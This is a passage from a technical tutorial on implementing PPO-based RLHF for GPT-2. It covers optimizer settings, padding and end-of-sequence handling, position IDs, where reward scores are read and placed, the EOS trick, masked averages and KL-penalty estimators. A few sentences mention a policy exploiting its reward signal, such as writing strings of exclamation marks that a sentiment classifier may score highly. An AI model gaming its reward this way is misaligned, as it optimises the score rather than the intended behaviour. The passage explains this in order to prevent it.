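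| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.0% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The last column makes the comparison convincing because changing just that term, with everything else still in PyTorch, returns all four numbers to about their values in OpenAI's program.

The difference between the two versions of Adam is real, but it isn't what ruins most students' runs. With GPT-2 small, Huang and colleagues found roughly similar performance under both. With GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's version led to much larger spikes in the KL divergence, up to 17.5 with one random seed on the sentiment task. Larger networks may be affected more because each weight has a smaller gradient, though the reproduction doesn't test that explanation. Even PyTorch's approximate KL of 0.0024 is well below 0.02, the level it normally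 stays under in games and robotics, according to the ICLR Blog Track's catalogue.

Later practice is consistent with this. The 2024 reproduction lists AdamW, a close variant, with the same $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-5}$. Hugging Face's PPO trainer defaults to $10^{-8}$, which makes the early steps even more aggressive, and the published command for its successful 1-billion-parameter run doesn't override that default. Both use a low learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. A student with GPT-2 small doesn't need to change the optimizer. With GPT-2 XL, raising the learning rate gradually over the first few hundred steps covers most of the period in which the two versions differ.

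## Padding, positions and the end-of-sequence token

The texts in a batch are rarely the same length, but PyTorch stores them in a rectangular array, so the program fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens. Padding should never change a probability, a score or an average. GPT-2 complicates this because it has no padding token.

It never needed one in pretraining. As Huang and colleagues explain in their 2023 reproduction, developers pretrain such models on packed data: they join many texts end to end with an EOS token between them and cut the result into chunks of the maximum length. Every chunk is full. When a student asks the `transformers` tokenizer to pad text for GPT-2, it therefore raises an error, and the error message suggests a fix that has become common practice:

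```python
tokenizer.pad_token = tokenizer.eos_token
```

### When padding and EOS share an ID

This line gets rid of the error but can produce a model that doesn't stop writing. Most RLHF projects first fine-tune the model on example responses with ordinary next-token prediction. The training code has to skip padding, and it often does so by finding every padding token and setting its label to −100, a value that PyTorch's loss function ignores. If padding and EOS share an ID, this step also removes the real EOS token at the end of each example:

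| Token in the example | " fun" | " to" | " watch" | EOS | padding | padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label with a shared ID | " fun" | " to" | " watch" | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Label with a separate ID | " fun" | " to" | " watch" | EOS | ignored | ignored |

The training loss looks normal because it omits only one token per text, but the model gets no gradient toward ending a response. For this reason, Huang and colleagues advise against using the same ID for padding and EOS in their 2024 reproduction, saying that a model trained this way often keeps sampling without stopping. They don't publish a side-by-side comparison, but they report that with a separate [PAD] token their final models always learned to end summaries with EOS.

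The damage may only show up during PPO, when every response runs to the length limit. If the program also gives unfinished responses a fixed low score, nearly all responses get the same score, and the policy has almost nothing to learn from except the KL penalty.

Sharing the ID is harmless if the program doesn't use token IDs alone to decide what counts as padding. For a response, it can keep everything up to and including the first EOS token:

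```python
eos = (response == eos_id).long()
mask = (eos.cumsum(1) - eos) == 0
```

The second line counts the EOS tokens before each position and keeps the positions where the count is zero. The count has to start after the prompt because GPT-2 also uses its EOS token to mark the beginning of a text, and TransformerLens, an interpretability library, puts that token in front of the prompt by default. Counting over the whole row would include that token and exclude every response position.

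The tokenizer gives a separate [PAD] token the ID 50257, but GPT-2's embedding table stops at 50256, so feeding that ID to the model causes an error. The 2023 code replaces the padding ID with 0 just before each forward pass and relies on the attention mask, an array of ones and zeros, to stop other tokens from using those positions.

The alternative is to add a row for [PAD] to the embedding table, but replacing the ID is simpler. GPT-2 uses the same table for its output, so the new row also creates a new logit, and the policy can now sample [PAD]. How often it does so depends on the row's starting values. GPT-2's logits are often around −110, whereas a row of small random numbers gives a logit near zero, so the softmax would assign almost all the probability to [PAD]. Recent versions of `transformers` start new rows close to the average of the old ones, which keeps the probability of [PAD]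 below about 1 in 50,000 at the start.

### Left for generation, right for training

During generation, the program samples the next token from the logits in the last column of the array. If a short prompt is padded on the right, its last column holds padding, and the model continues the padding instead of the prompt. Prompts therefore need padding on the left, so that they all end in the last column.

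Complete training texts are usually padded on the right. GPT-2 uses causal attention, so real tokens can't attend to the padding after them, and the first real token is always in the first position. The outputs at the real tokens are therefore correct even without an attention mask. With left padding, omitting the mask changes all of these outputs.

A program that fine-tunes, trains a reward model and runs PPO has to handle both left and right padding. In their 2024 reproduction, Huang and colleagues padded texts on the right, to 562 tokens for fine-tuning and 638 for the reward model. For PPO, they padded prompts on the left to 512 tokens, and each row was 565 tokens long with the response. The reward model was therefore trained on rows padded on the right but had to score rows padded on the left, or on both sides if the prompt was short and the response ended early.

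Each summarization prompt ends with the cue "TL;DR:", so cutting an overlong prompt from the end would remove the cue. The 2024 code keeps the cue and instead drops the last paragraph of the Reddit post, which in one example shortened the prompt from 519 tokens to 449.

### Position indices

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions and adds it to the embedding of the token at that position. If two padding tokens precede the prompt and the program counts positions from the first padding token, the prompt's first token gets the vector for position 2 instead of position 0. An attention mask doesn't correct this because it only controls which tokens can attend to which.

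The 2023 reproduction shows the correct computation on "usually, he would", with two padding tokens added to the prompt "usually". OpenAI's program put the padding after the prompt, so it sits in the middle of the row, while the PyTorch version puts it on the left. The table shows the position indices and the first logit at each position, rounded to two decimals:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
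|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: token | "usually" | padding | padding | "," | " he" | " would" |
| OpenAI: position | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI: first logit | −35.29 | −35.29 | −35.29 | −111.30 | −111.52 | −122.70 |
| PyTorch: token | padding | padding | "usually" | "," | " he" | " would" |
| PyTorch: position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| PyTorch: first logit | −26.94 | −27.17 | −35.29 | −111.30 | −111.52 | −122.70 |

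Both programs number the four real tokens 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the logits they print at those tokens agree to within about 0.0001. The logits at the padding differ, but this doesn't matter as long as no later computation uses them.

The PyTorch code computes each column's position from the attention mask by counting the real tokens before it. For the mask 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, the running total is 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and subtracting the mask gives the positions 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3.

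In `transformers`, the `generate` method works out positions from the attention mask, but GPT-2's ordinary forward pass numbers the columns from zero unless the caller supplies `position_ids`. The easiest mistake here is to pass only the attention mask to both, which samples tokens from the right distribution but scores them under the wrong one. The ratio test doesn't catch this. Supplying `position_ids` to `generate` as well doesn't solve the problem, because Huang and colleagues note in a code comment that generation collapsed when they did so.

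If code doesn't adjust position IDs for left padding, the mistake may go unnoticed on Pythia until someone runs the code on GPT-2. Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, so position affects attention only through the distance between tokens. Shifting a whole text two columns to the right keeps those distances the same, so the results change only by rounding error.

To test the positions, run a prompt alone and then with padding. Here `ids` holds one unpadded prompt with shape (1, length), and `F` is `torch.nn.functional`:

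```python
alone = model(ids).logits[0, -1]

padded = F.pad(ids, (7, 0))
mask = F.pad(torch.ones_like(ids), (7, 0))
pos = mask.cumsum(1) - mask
out = model(padded, attention_mask=mask, position_ids=pos)
print((alone - out.logits[0, -1]).abs().max())
```

In 32-bit arithmetic with dropout off, the difference should be well below 0.01. Removing `position_ids` should make it much larger, which confirms that the test can fail. The test is most useful when it calls the student's own scoring function rather than the model directly.

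Even correct code gives slightly different scores when the padding changes, because padding changes the order of the arithmetic. Huang and colleagues found that switching the padding side changed the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's average score on the fine-tuning data by about 0.0005. That shift is negligible, since the model's scores on the validation data had a standard deviation of about 1.9, but a shift of 0.5 would indicate a bug. Scores for single texts may have moved by more than the average did, because increases and decreases cancel out.

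### Reading the score

A reward model built from a language model outputs a number at every position, but usually only one of them is the score. In the 2024 reproduction, the training loss applied only to the output at the EOS token. Huang and colleagues print the outputs for a summary by one of their 1-billion-parameter policies, which ends like this:

| Token | " leave" | " me" | " alone" | "?" | EOS |
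|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's output | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The score is 0.65. The first six tokens have outputs between −4.47 and −7.04, and Huang and colleagues saw almost only negative numbers before EOS for every policy and reward model they examined. Training never compared those earlier outputs with anything, so the row is not a running grade that improves toward the end. Taking the score from the output at " alone" would make a fairly good summary look bad.

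The 2024 code finds the EOS token by looking for the first padding token and going back one position. That works on the right-padded texts used to train the reward model, but copying it into a PPO program can go wrong in two ways:

- If the prompt has padding on the left, the first padding token is in column 0. One position back is index −1, which in PyTorch means the last column. The search should start where the response starts.
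- If padding and EOS share an ID, the first "padding" token is the EOS token itself, and the code reads the token before it. In the example, the score becomes 0.24.

Reading the reward from the last column with `[:, -1]` is risky when responses end in padding. OpenAI's 2019 program did this even after it had cut a response short and padded the rest, but it was probably safe there. The program's logits show that each padding position repeats the output of the last real token before it. The reward model used the same network code, so its last column should also have held the right score. In `transformers`, padding positions have their own outputs, so the same line returns a meaningless number without raising an error.

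Only the EOS output counts in the 2024 reward models, but some other reward models are trained on more than the final position. The code in Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, a tutorial on reproducing OpenAI's summarization work, compares two summaries at every position from where they first differ to the end of the longer one. The last few outputs compared for the shorter summary therefore come from its padding. If the shorter summary is the preferred one, its recorded score also comes from padding, at a position that depends on the length of the other summary.

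In general, PPO should read the score at the same position used in the reward model's training. Of the two reproductions, the 2023 post describes OpenAI's later program as reading the position before EOS, while the 2024 code reads EOS itself. Either works as long as reward model training and PPO use the same position.

### Placing the score

A sentiment classifier returns one number per text, so the movie exercise avoids the reading problem. The program still has to add that number to the reward of the last generated token. Lambert lists putting it at `[:, -1]` among the common silent bugs. The correct position comes from the completion mask:

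```python
last = mask.long().cumsum(1).argmax(1)
rows = torch.arange(len(last), device=last.device)
rewards[rows, last] += scores
```

The running total of the mask reaches its maximum at the last real token and stays there. `argmax` returns the first position with the maximum, which is the position of the last real token.

Suppose a response consists of "fun to watch" and an EOS token in an array with 20 columns. The score of 0.9 belongs in column 3, counting from 0, but `[:, -1]` puts it in column 19. If the advantage calculation runs back through the padding, it multiplies the score's direct contribution by 0.95 at each column, so 44% of it reaches the EOS token. The value head's predictions for the padding also affect the EOS token's advantage.

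If the program masks the padding before it computes advantages, every response that doesn't fill all 20 columns loses its score. With a classifier that returns probabilities, a shorter response then gets 0 and a full-length one gets, say, 0.7, so the policy learns not to stop. With a reward model whose scores are mostly negative, the policy learns to stop as early as possible. A student who sees response lengths drift steadily in one direction should check where the scores are placed before suspecting the reward model.

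### The EOS trick

If only the output at EOS is a valid score, a response without an EOS token has no valid score. Many programs solve this with what Huang and colleagues call the "EOS trick":

1. Sample a fixed number of tokens, 53 in the 2024 reproduction, and continue past any EOS token.
2. Replace everything after the first EOS token with padding.
3. Score the shortened response. If it contains no EOS token, use −1 as its score.

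The trick gives every response a defined score and discourages the policy from writing past the limit. Huang and colleagues inferred it from OpenAI's code and from the behavior of its released model, whose summaries always ended with EOS in fewer than 48 tokens. The details are uncertain. In their 2023 post, OpenAI's summarization program stops at EOS, while in their 2024 paper it keeps sampling and truncates the response afterward. Both methods produce the same truncated responses, but stopping early saves time.

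The idea dates to 2019, when OpenAI's style tasks used a full stop in place of EOS. The program sampled 24 tokens, looked for the first full stop at or after token 16, and cut the response there. A response with no full stop in that range scored −1. Ziegler and colleagues called this rule a "crude approximation" to the end of a sentence, used to make the samples easier for people to judge.

The −1 made sense there because OpenAI had normalized its reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses, so −1 meant one standard deviation below average. In a program with a different scale of scores, the same −1 can reward the endless responses it is meant to penalize. The 2024 paper includes an example of such scores but doesn't comment on it. For one Reddit post, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −3.42 to the fine-tuned model's summary and −1.66 to the human-written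 one, both of which ended properly. An endless response to the same post would have received −1, a higher score than either. The PPO-trained model's summary scored 2.87, so the problem can disappear as the policy improves, but a student's run may not get that far.

Hugging Face's trainer applies a different rule under the same name. According to the Hugging Face page, the option `missing_eos_penalty` subtracts a fixed amount from the score instead of replacing it. If an unfinished response ends on a token where the reward model outputs −4.63, replacement gives it −1, whereas subtracting a penalty of 1 gives it −5.63. The subtraction starts from a number that isn't a real score, but because such numbers are nearly always low, subtraction is less likely than replacement to make the policy favor responses that never end.

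The trainer leaves both this penalty and the stop token off by default. The command for Hugging Face's successful 1-billion-parameter run sets `--missing_eos_penalty 1.0` and `--stop_token eos`, so a student who copies only its learning rate and batch size will run without either. The trainer also logs the number of EOS tokens generated. A count near zero on a summarization task points to the fine-tuning fault described above or to a length limit that is too short. Huang and colleagues set the limit to 53 tokens because that is the length of the longest reference summary under Pythia's tokenizer.

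Giving a score of −1 to responses without an end-of-sequence token doesn't suit the movie review exercise. GPT-2 rarely ends a review within 20 tokens, so nearly every response would get −1. Students who want complete sentences can check for a full stop instead, as was done in 2019, with a penalty that fits scores between 0 and 1.

### Averages over padding

Both losses and most logged statistics are averages over tokens, and a plain `.mean()` includes the padding. Lambert compares ways of averaging on two responses. One has five tokens with losses 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, and the other has ten tokens, nine with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 10. The last row of the table adds a faulty average that also counts the short response's five padding positions, each with a loss of 3.

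| Method | Batch loss | Weight of a token in the short response | Weight of a token in the long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each response, then across responses | 2.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sum over all real tokens, divided by their number | 2.20 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Sum over all real tokens, divided by the full array size | 1.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Plain mean, padding included | 2.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

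The faulty 2.40 is easy to miss next to 2.35 and 2.20 because the three correct methods also give different results. Averaging within each response gives tokens in short responses more weight, which Lambert says can bias the policy against long ones. Dividing by the number of real tokens lets long responses contribute more in total and can favor wordiness. Dividing by the full array size is also legitimate, but only after the mask has set the padding losses to zero. A student should choose among the three deliberately.

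Without the mask, the policy loss also covers the padding. If the program has replaced the padding ID with 0, the padding tokens are exclamation marks, because ID 0 is "!" in GPT-2's vocabulary. A positive advantage at those positions then trains the policy to write strings of exclamation marks, which the sentiment classifier may score highly.

Padding distorts averages even when it holds only zeros. If a five-token response has a KL divergence of 0.1 per token, the average over 20 padded columns is 0.025. As the policy learns to stop sooner, the reported divergence falls even if its word choice has not changed. Padding similarly distorts the batch statistics used to rescale advantages.

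The completion mask can include or exclude the EOS token, and Lambert accepts either as long as the program is consistent. Including it is better for a policy that should learn when to stop, because the policy generates EOS itself and the score is usually assigned at that position. If the mask excludes EOS, a response consisting only of EOS has a masked length of zero. Dividing by that length gives NaN ("not a number"), which can spread to every weight in one update. Lambert prevents this by applying `.clamp_min(1)` to the denominator.

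### A classifier without its mask

The movie exercise seems safe from nearly all the mistakes described above, so a student can make them and still get correct results. Every row starts with the same four tokens, the program ignores EOS, and each response has exactly 20 tokens. The GPT-2 part of the program therefore has no padding, so default positions are correct, `[:, -1]` is the last generated token, and a plain mean over the response is the right mean.

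The classifier is the exception, because it has its own tokenizer. The program turns GPT-2's tokens back into text, and DistilBERT, the small network commonly used as the classifier, splits that text differently. Twenty-four GPT-2 tokens may become 26 DistilBERT tokens in one sample and 32 in another, so the shorter samples need padding. Published student code for the exercise, from 2025, handles it like this, in simplified form:

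```python
batch = cls_tokenizer(texts, padding=True, return_tensors="pt")
logits = cls_model(batch["input_ids"]).logits
```

The tokenizer returns token IDs and an attention mask, but the second line passes on only the IDs. In Hugging Face's DistilBERT code, every attention layer uses a mask with one entry per position. If the caller doesn't supply a mask, the model defaults to all ones, which treats the padding as text. The code still runs, though some versions of `transformers` log a warning.

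Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* recommends right padding for BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives, because BERT uses absolute position embeddings. Right padding gives the real tokens the correct positions here, but the attention is still wrong. DistilBERT attends in both directions, so the first token, which it uses for classification, can also attend to the padding. In a 26-token sample padded to 32, almost a fifth of that token's attention would go to padding if it attended to all positions equally.

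A text's score therefore depends on the longest text in its batch. This adds noise to the reward. It may also add a bias, because the policy can change the amount of padding by choosing words that DistilBERT splits into more pieces. No one has published measurements of the effect on training, but it is probably modest. The classifier can still tell very positive reviews from very negative ones despite the padding, and the student's runs still reached average scores of nearly 0.9, which also makes the bug easy to miss.

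Calling `cls_model(**batch)` fixes this by passing the mask along with the IDs. With the mask, padding has no visible effect. A DistilBERT sentiment model gives the six-token sentence "I hate this." logits of 3.95 for negative and −3.14 for positive, with or without ten padding tokens after it.

The same omission can be harmless in course code. In a DeepLearning.AI forum thread, *Difficulty understanding Roberta reward model behavior*, a learner quotes code from a lab that uses a hate-speech classifier as the reward model. The code passes only token IDs, but it scores one sentence at a time, so there is no padding to mask. The omission becomes a problem when someone copies the call into a program that scores 128 texts at once.

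### Bringing the errors out

When a student moves from movie reviews to summaries, prompts vary in length and responses end early, so padding and EOS mistakes that previously had no effect all appear at once. It is easier to find them beforehand with a batch of two rows. The first row should have a short prompt and a response that ends after three tokens, and the second a long prompt and a response that never produces EOS. With 20 response columns and EOS included in the completion mask, the mask should contain 4 ones in the first row and 20 in the second, and the scores should be placed in columns 3 and 19.

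Two changes to this batch should then leave every log-probability, score and loss the same, apart from rounding. Replacing the padding with random tokens while keeping the masks fixed exposes a missing attention mask or an average that includes padding. Adding five more columns of padding on each side and extending the masks to match exposes wrong positions and any use of `[:, -1]`, though a loss that deliberately divides by the array size will shrink in proportion. The equivalent test for the classifier is to score a text alone and then in a batch with a much longer one.

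## The KL penalty: estimating it and applying it

Once the log-probabilities are correct, the program can use them to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. At a single position, the KL divergence from policy to reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_v \pi(v)\,\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters: this version, the reverse KL, weights each token by how often the policy writes it. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, weights each token by how often the reference policy would write it. RLHF penalizes the reverse KL.

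For a whole response, the same formula sums over every possible response. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, too many to sum over, so programs estimate the divergence from the responses in the rollout. Most programs use only the tokens that the policy sampled, because they have already stored the two log-probabilities for each.

### Three estimates from one token

Three estimators are in common use, all from a short blog post: Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, called them $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$. For a sampled token $y$, let $\ell = \log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. Then

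$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 + \ell$$

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to compare them. The true KL in this example is 0.0305.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| Reference policy | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| $k_1$ | −0.182 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.0305 | 0.255 |
| $k_2$ | 0.017 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.0330 | 0.033 |
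| $k_3$ | 0.018 | 0.072 | 0 | 0.0305 | 0.028 |

The averages weight each token by its probability under the policy. $k_1$ averages to the true KL, but has a standard deviation eight times that value. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true KL takes about 7,000 sampled tokens with $k_1$ and about 85 with $k_3$.

$k_2$ is 8% too high here. Its bias is small because half the squared log-ratio and the KL agree up to second order when two distributions are close. The bias grows with the distance between them. In Schulman's tests on pairs of normal distributions, it was 0.2% at a true KL of 0.005 and 25% at a true KL of 0.5.

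$k_3$ removes the bias by adding a standard control variate to $k_1$, a term that averages to zero and tends to cancel the noise in $k_1$. The average of $u$ over the policy's own samples is $\sum_v \pi(v)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)/\pi(v) = 1$, so adding any multiple of $u - 1$ leaves the average of $k_1$ unchanged. A multiple of 1 is convenient because it guarantees that $k_3$ is never negative. In the example, the best multiple is 1.10, which would cut the standard deviation to 0.015, but finding it requires the full distributions.

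In Schulman's test with the smaller KL, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for $k_3$. With the larger KL, the two were much closer, at 2 and 1.7 times. $k_3$ can also produce extreme values. If the policy samples a token that is 100 times more likely under the reference policy than under the policy itself, $k_3$ is about 94 and $k_1$ is −4.6. One such token can dominate a batch average.

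### Summing over the vocabulary

A program for GPT-2 can avoid the choice by computing the formula exactly at each position:

```python
lp = policy_logits.log_softmax(-1)
lr = ref_logits.log_softmax(-1)
kl = (lp.exp() * (lp - lr)).sum(-1)   # one number per position
```

The intermediate results take several times as much memory as the logits, but processing 16 responses at a time keeps each array to 64 megabytes. Larger projects often skip the exact sum. The penalty function in verl, a reinforcement learning library from ByteDance, has a "full" option for computing this sum, but selecting it raises an error.

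*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) analyzes this approach as a Rao-Blackwellized estimator, named after a theorem about reducing variance by replacing a random quantity with its average. The program still samples responses at random, but at each position it averages over all possible next tokens instead of using only the sampled one. The result is unbiased, and in the three-token example it is always 0.0305.

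PyTorch's built-in function for the exact sum, `F.kl_div`, is easy to misuse. Its second argument is the distribution that weights the sum, so `F.kl_div(lp, lr, log_target=True)` computes the forward KL. In the example, that gives 0.0283 instead of 0.0305, a difference small enough to miss. By default, the function also averages over every element of the array, including the vocabulary dimension, so with GPT-2 the result is 50,257 times too small.

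### A good estimate can have the wrong gradient

Schulman wrote about estimating the KL, which he notes is often used only as a diagnostic in reinforcement learning. A KL penalty also has to change the policy, and an unbiased estimator of the KL can still produce the wrong policy update.

The problem arises when a program adds $\beta k_1$, $\beta k_2$ or $\beta k_3$ to its loss and backpropagates. The tokens in the batch are fixed by then, so PyTorch differentiates the formula for each token and knows nothing of the fact that changing the policy also changes which tokens come up. Write $s = \nabla \log \pi(y)$ for the direction in weight space that makes the sampled token more likely. Averaged over fresh samples from the policy, $s$ is zero:

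$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \sum_v \pi(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v) = \sum_v \nabla\pi(v) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The gradient that the penalty should have follows from differentiating the definition of the KL:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_v \nabla\pi(v)\,\ell(v) + \sum_v \pi(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v) = \mathbb{E}[\ell\, s]$$

The second sum is the zero from the line before. The three estimators can now be compared with this target.

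- For $k_1$, the reference policy is constant, so the gradient is just $s$. Its average is zero. The penalty has no systematic effect and only adds noise.
- For $k_2$, the chain rule gives $\ell s$. Its average is exactly the gradient of the intended KL, even though the value of $k_2$ is biased.
- For $k_3$, the gradient is $(1-u)\,s$. Its average is $-\mathbb{E}[u\,s] = -\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v)$, which is the gradient of the forward KL.

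*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results. The difference between $k_2$ and $k_3$ is small near the reference policy and grows with distance. If the policy makes a token ten times more likely than the reference does, $k_2$ multiplies $s$ by 2.3 and $k_3$ multiplies it by 0.9. The $k_3$ factor can never exceed 1. If the policy makes the token ten times less likely, the factors are −2.3 and −9.

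In verl, the code limits $k_3$ to a maximum of 10 for numerical stability. A clamped value has no gradient, so the penalty stops acting on any sampled token whose probability has fallen more than about 13.6-fold, just where it would be strongest. The library also offers "k3+", which reports the value of $k_3$ but backpropagates through $k_2$:

```python
loss_kl = k2 - k2.detach() + k3.detach()
```

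The first two terms cancel in value but not in gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the same construction.

These derivations assume fresh samples, but PPO reuses them. After the first update, the tokens still come from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so the average of $s$ is no longer zero. Minimizing $k_1$ then lowers the probability of every stored token, regardless of its probability under the reference policy. The gradient of $k_2$ also becomes biased, though according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* the bias is generally smaller than for $k_1$ or $k_3$.

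Multiplying the estimator by the policy ratio $\rho$ corrects for this. As the gradient of $\rho$ is $\rho s$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla(\rho k_3) = \rho s\,(k_3 + 1 - u) = \rho\,\ell\, s$$

which averages to the intended gradient on old and fresh samples alike. It works only if the gradient flows through $\rho$. On the first minibatch, $\rho$ equals 1 for every token, so a program that leaves it out or detaches it gets the same loss value and the gradient of the wrong KL.

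The exact sum avoids all these problems because its gradient at a given position doesn't depend on which token was sampled there. It is the safest option for a student who wants the penalty in the loss.

### In the reward or in the loss

The standard PPO loop subtracts $\beta k_1$ from the rewards without backpropagating through it. In the framework of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), the penalty multiplies $s$ by a coefficient whether it is placed in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the coefficient is the estimate itself. For $k_1$ this is $\ell$, the correct coefficient, which $k_2$ also gives when placed in the loss.

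For each combination, the table shows the expected gradient with respect to each logit in the three-token example. The penalty moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient.

| Estimator and placement | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended gradient | −0.106 | 0.112 | −0.006 |
| $k_1$ in the reward | −0.106 | 0.112 | −0.006 |
| $k_2$ in the reward | −0.008 | 0.015 | −0.007 |
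| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.006 | 0.012 | −0.006 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | −0.106 | 0.112 | −0.006 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | −0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

With $k_3$ in the reward, token B is pulled back toward the reference policy with only a ninth of the intended force, because $k_3$ is never negative. The policy samples token A less often than the reference policy does, so sampling it should add a small bonus to the reward. $k_1$ adds this bonus, but $k_3$ subtracts a penalty. The effect is worse when the policy is far from the reference. Suppose the policy has cut a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.03. When it samples that token, $k_1$ is −3.0 and $k_3$ is 16.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, $k_1$ gives a bonus of 0.3, while $k_3$ gives a penalty of 1.6, which is larger than the sentiment classifier's maximum reward. The policy therefore learns to avoid the token, when sampling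 it more often would bring it closer to the reference.

Hugging Face's PPO trainer allows $k_3$ in the reward through its `kl_estimator` option. The default is "k1", but Hugging Face describes "k3" with Schulman's phrase that it "appears to be a strictly better estimator". That is true for estimating the value of the KL, but a student who chooses "k3" for this reason will be using it in the reward.

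Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four of the combinations on language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with RLOO instead of PPO and with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1:

- $k_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$.
- $k_1$ in the loss was unstable in several runs. Where it was stable, the results resembled training without a penalty, as the zero gradient predicts.
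- $k_3$ in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, was stable.
- $k_1$ in the reward was stable and gave better models than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions. Llama's were 16% and 4% higher.

In another test with Qwen, Shah and colleagues used the same estimator in both the reward and the loss. In theory, this makes the gradient correct for $k_3$ too, because the bias in one place cancels the bias in the other. With either estimator, using it in both places did better than using $k_3$ in the loss alone. This fits the theory but doesn't show why the gap exists. The policies trained with $k_1$ in the reward had lower entropy, and those trained with $k_3$ in the loss stayed closer to the reference policy in forward KL. Shah and colleagues say that neither observation explains the difference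 in scores.

The collapse of $k_3$ in the reward probably also applies to a small PPO program, since it follows from arithmetic that is the same for any model. The pattern also held when Shah and colleagues took several updates per batch, which brings the setup closer to PPO: $k_1$ in the reward remained stable, while $k_1$ in the loss and $k_3$ in the reward became less stable than before. The percentages are less likely to carry over, because the models were more than fifty times the size of GPT-2 small and had no value head.

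In their experiments, larger values of $\beta$ gave worse scores, and on a code-reasoning task the best run had no penalty at all. Dropping the penalty would be dangerous when the reward comes from a sentiment classifier. Their tasks have answers that a program can check, whereas a sentiment classifier is much easier to exploit, and the penalty keeps the policy from exploiting it.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) seems to contradict the finding that $k_3$ is stable in the loss. It found that $k_3$ produced severe gradient spikes in diffusion language models, which fill in text in any order rather than left to right. The results probably differ because Shah and colleagues computed $k_3$ for each token and summed the results, whereas the diffusion work applied it to whole sequences. Since $k_3$ contains an exponential, this can change its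 value enormously. If a response has a total log-ratio of −10 spread evenly over 20 tokens, the per-token version sums to about 3, and the sequence version is about 22,000. In PPO code, it is also easy to sum the log-ratios by mistake before applying $k_3$.

In the same comparison, using $k_1$ in the loss drove the KL estimate far below zero while the gradient norm grew uncontrollably. This would be expected if the program reuses samples, since gradient updates can always lower $k_1$ by making the stored tokens less likely.

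The derivation above covers one position, but an early token also influences how far the policy and the reference policy diverge later in the response. When the penalty is in the reward, the advantages carry later penalties back to earlier tokens. A per-token penalty in the loss omits this effect and covers only the divergence at each token's own position. However, the loss penalty doesn't depend on the value head, and the program recomputes it at every update instead of freezing it at rollout. Combining $k_1$ in the reward with $k_2$ or the exact sum in the loss applies roughly twice the intended penalty.

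For PPO on GPT-2, the evidence favors the traditional practice of putting $k_1$ in the reward. The $k_3$ estimator and the exact sum are still useful for logging.

### When the reading is negative

Estimates of the KL divergence can be negative even though the true value can't. In the three-token example, $k_1$ is −0.182 half the time. Averages over a batch can also be negative early in training, when the policy has barely moved. With 128 responses of 20 tokens, the standard error is about half the true value when the KL is 0.06 per response, so negative averages should be rare above that level. If every position matched the example, the KL per response would be 0.61, with a standard error of 0.10.

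An average that stays negative therefore signals a fault, usually that the tokens don't come from the distribution that the program uses to score them. Each row of the following table makes one mistake in the three-token example:

| What the program does | Average $k_1$ | Average $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 0.0305 | 0.0305 |
| Always takes the most likely token | −0.182 | 0.018 |
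| Samples from the reference policy | −0.028 | 0.025 |
| Samples at temperature 0.5, scores at 1 | −0.024 | 0.029 |
| Subtracts in the wrong order | −0.0305 | 0.036 |

If the program always takes the top token, it selects only token A, to which the policy assigns a lower probability than the reference policy does. The case in the third row can occur when the program never updates the inference engine's initial weights.

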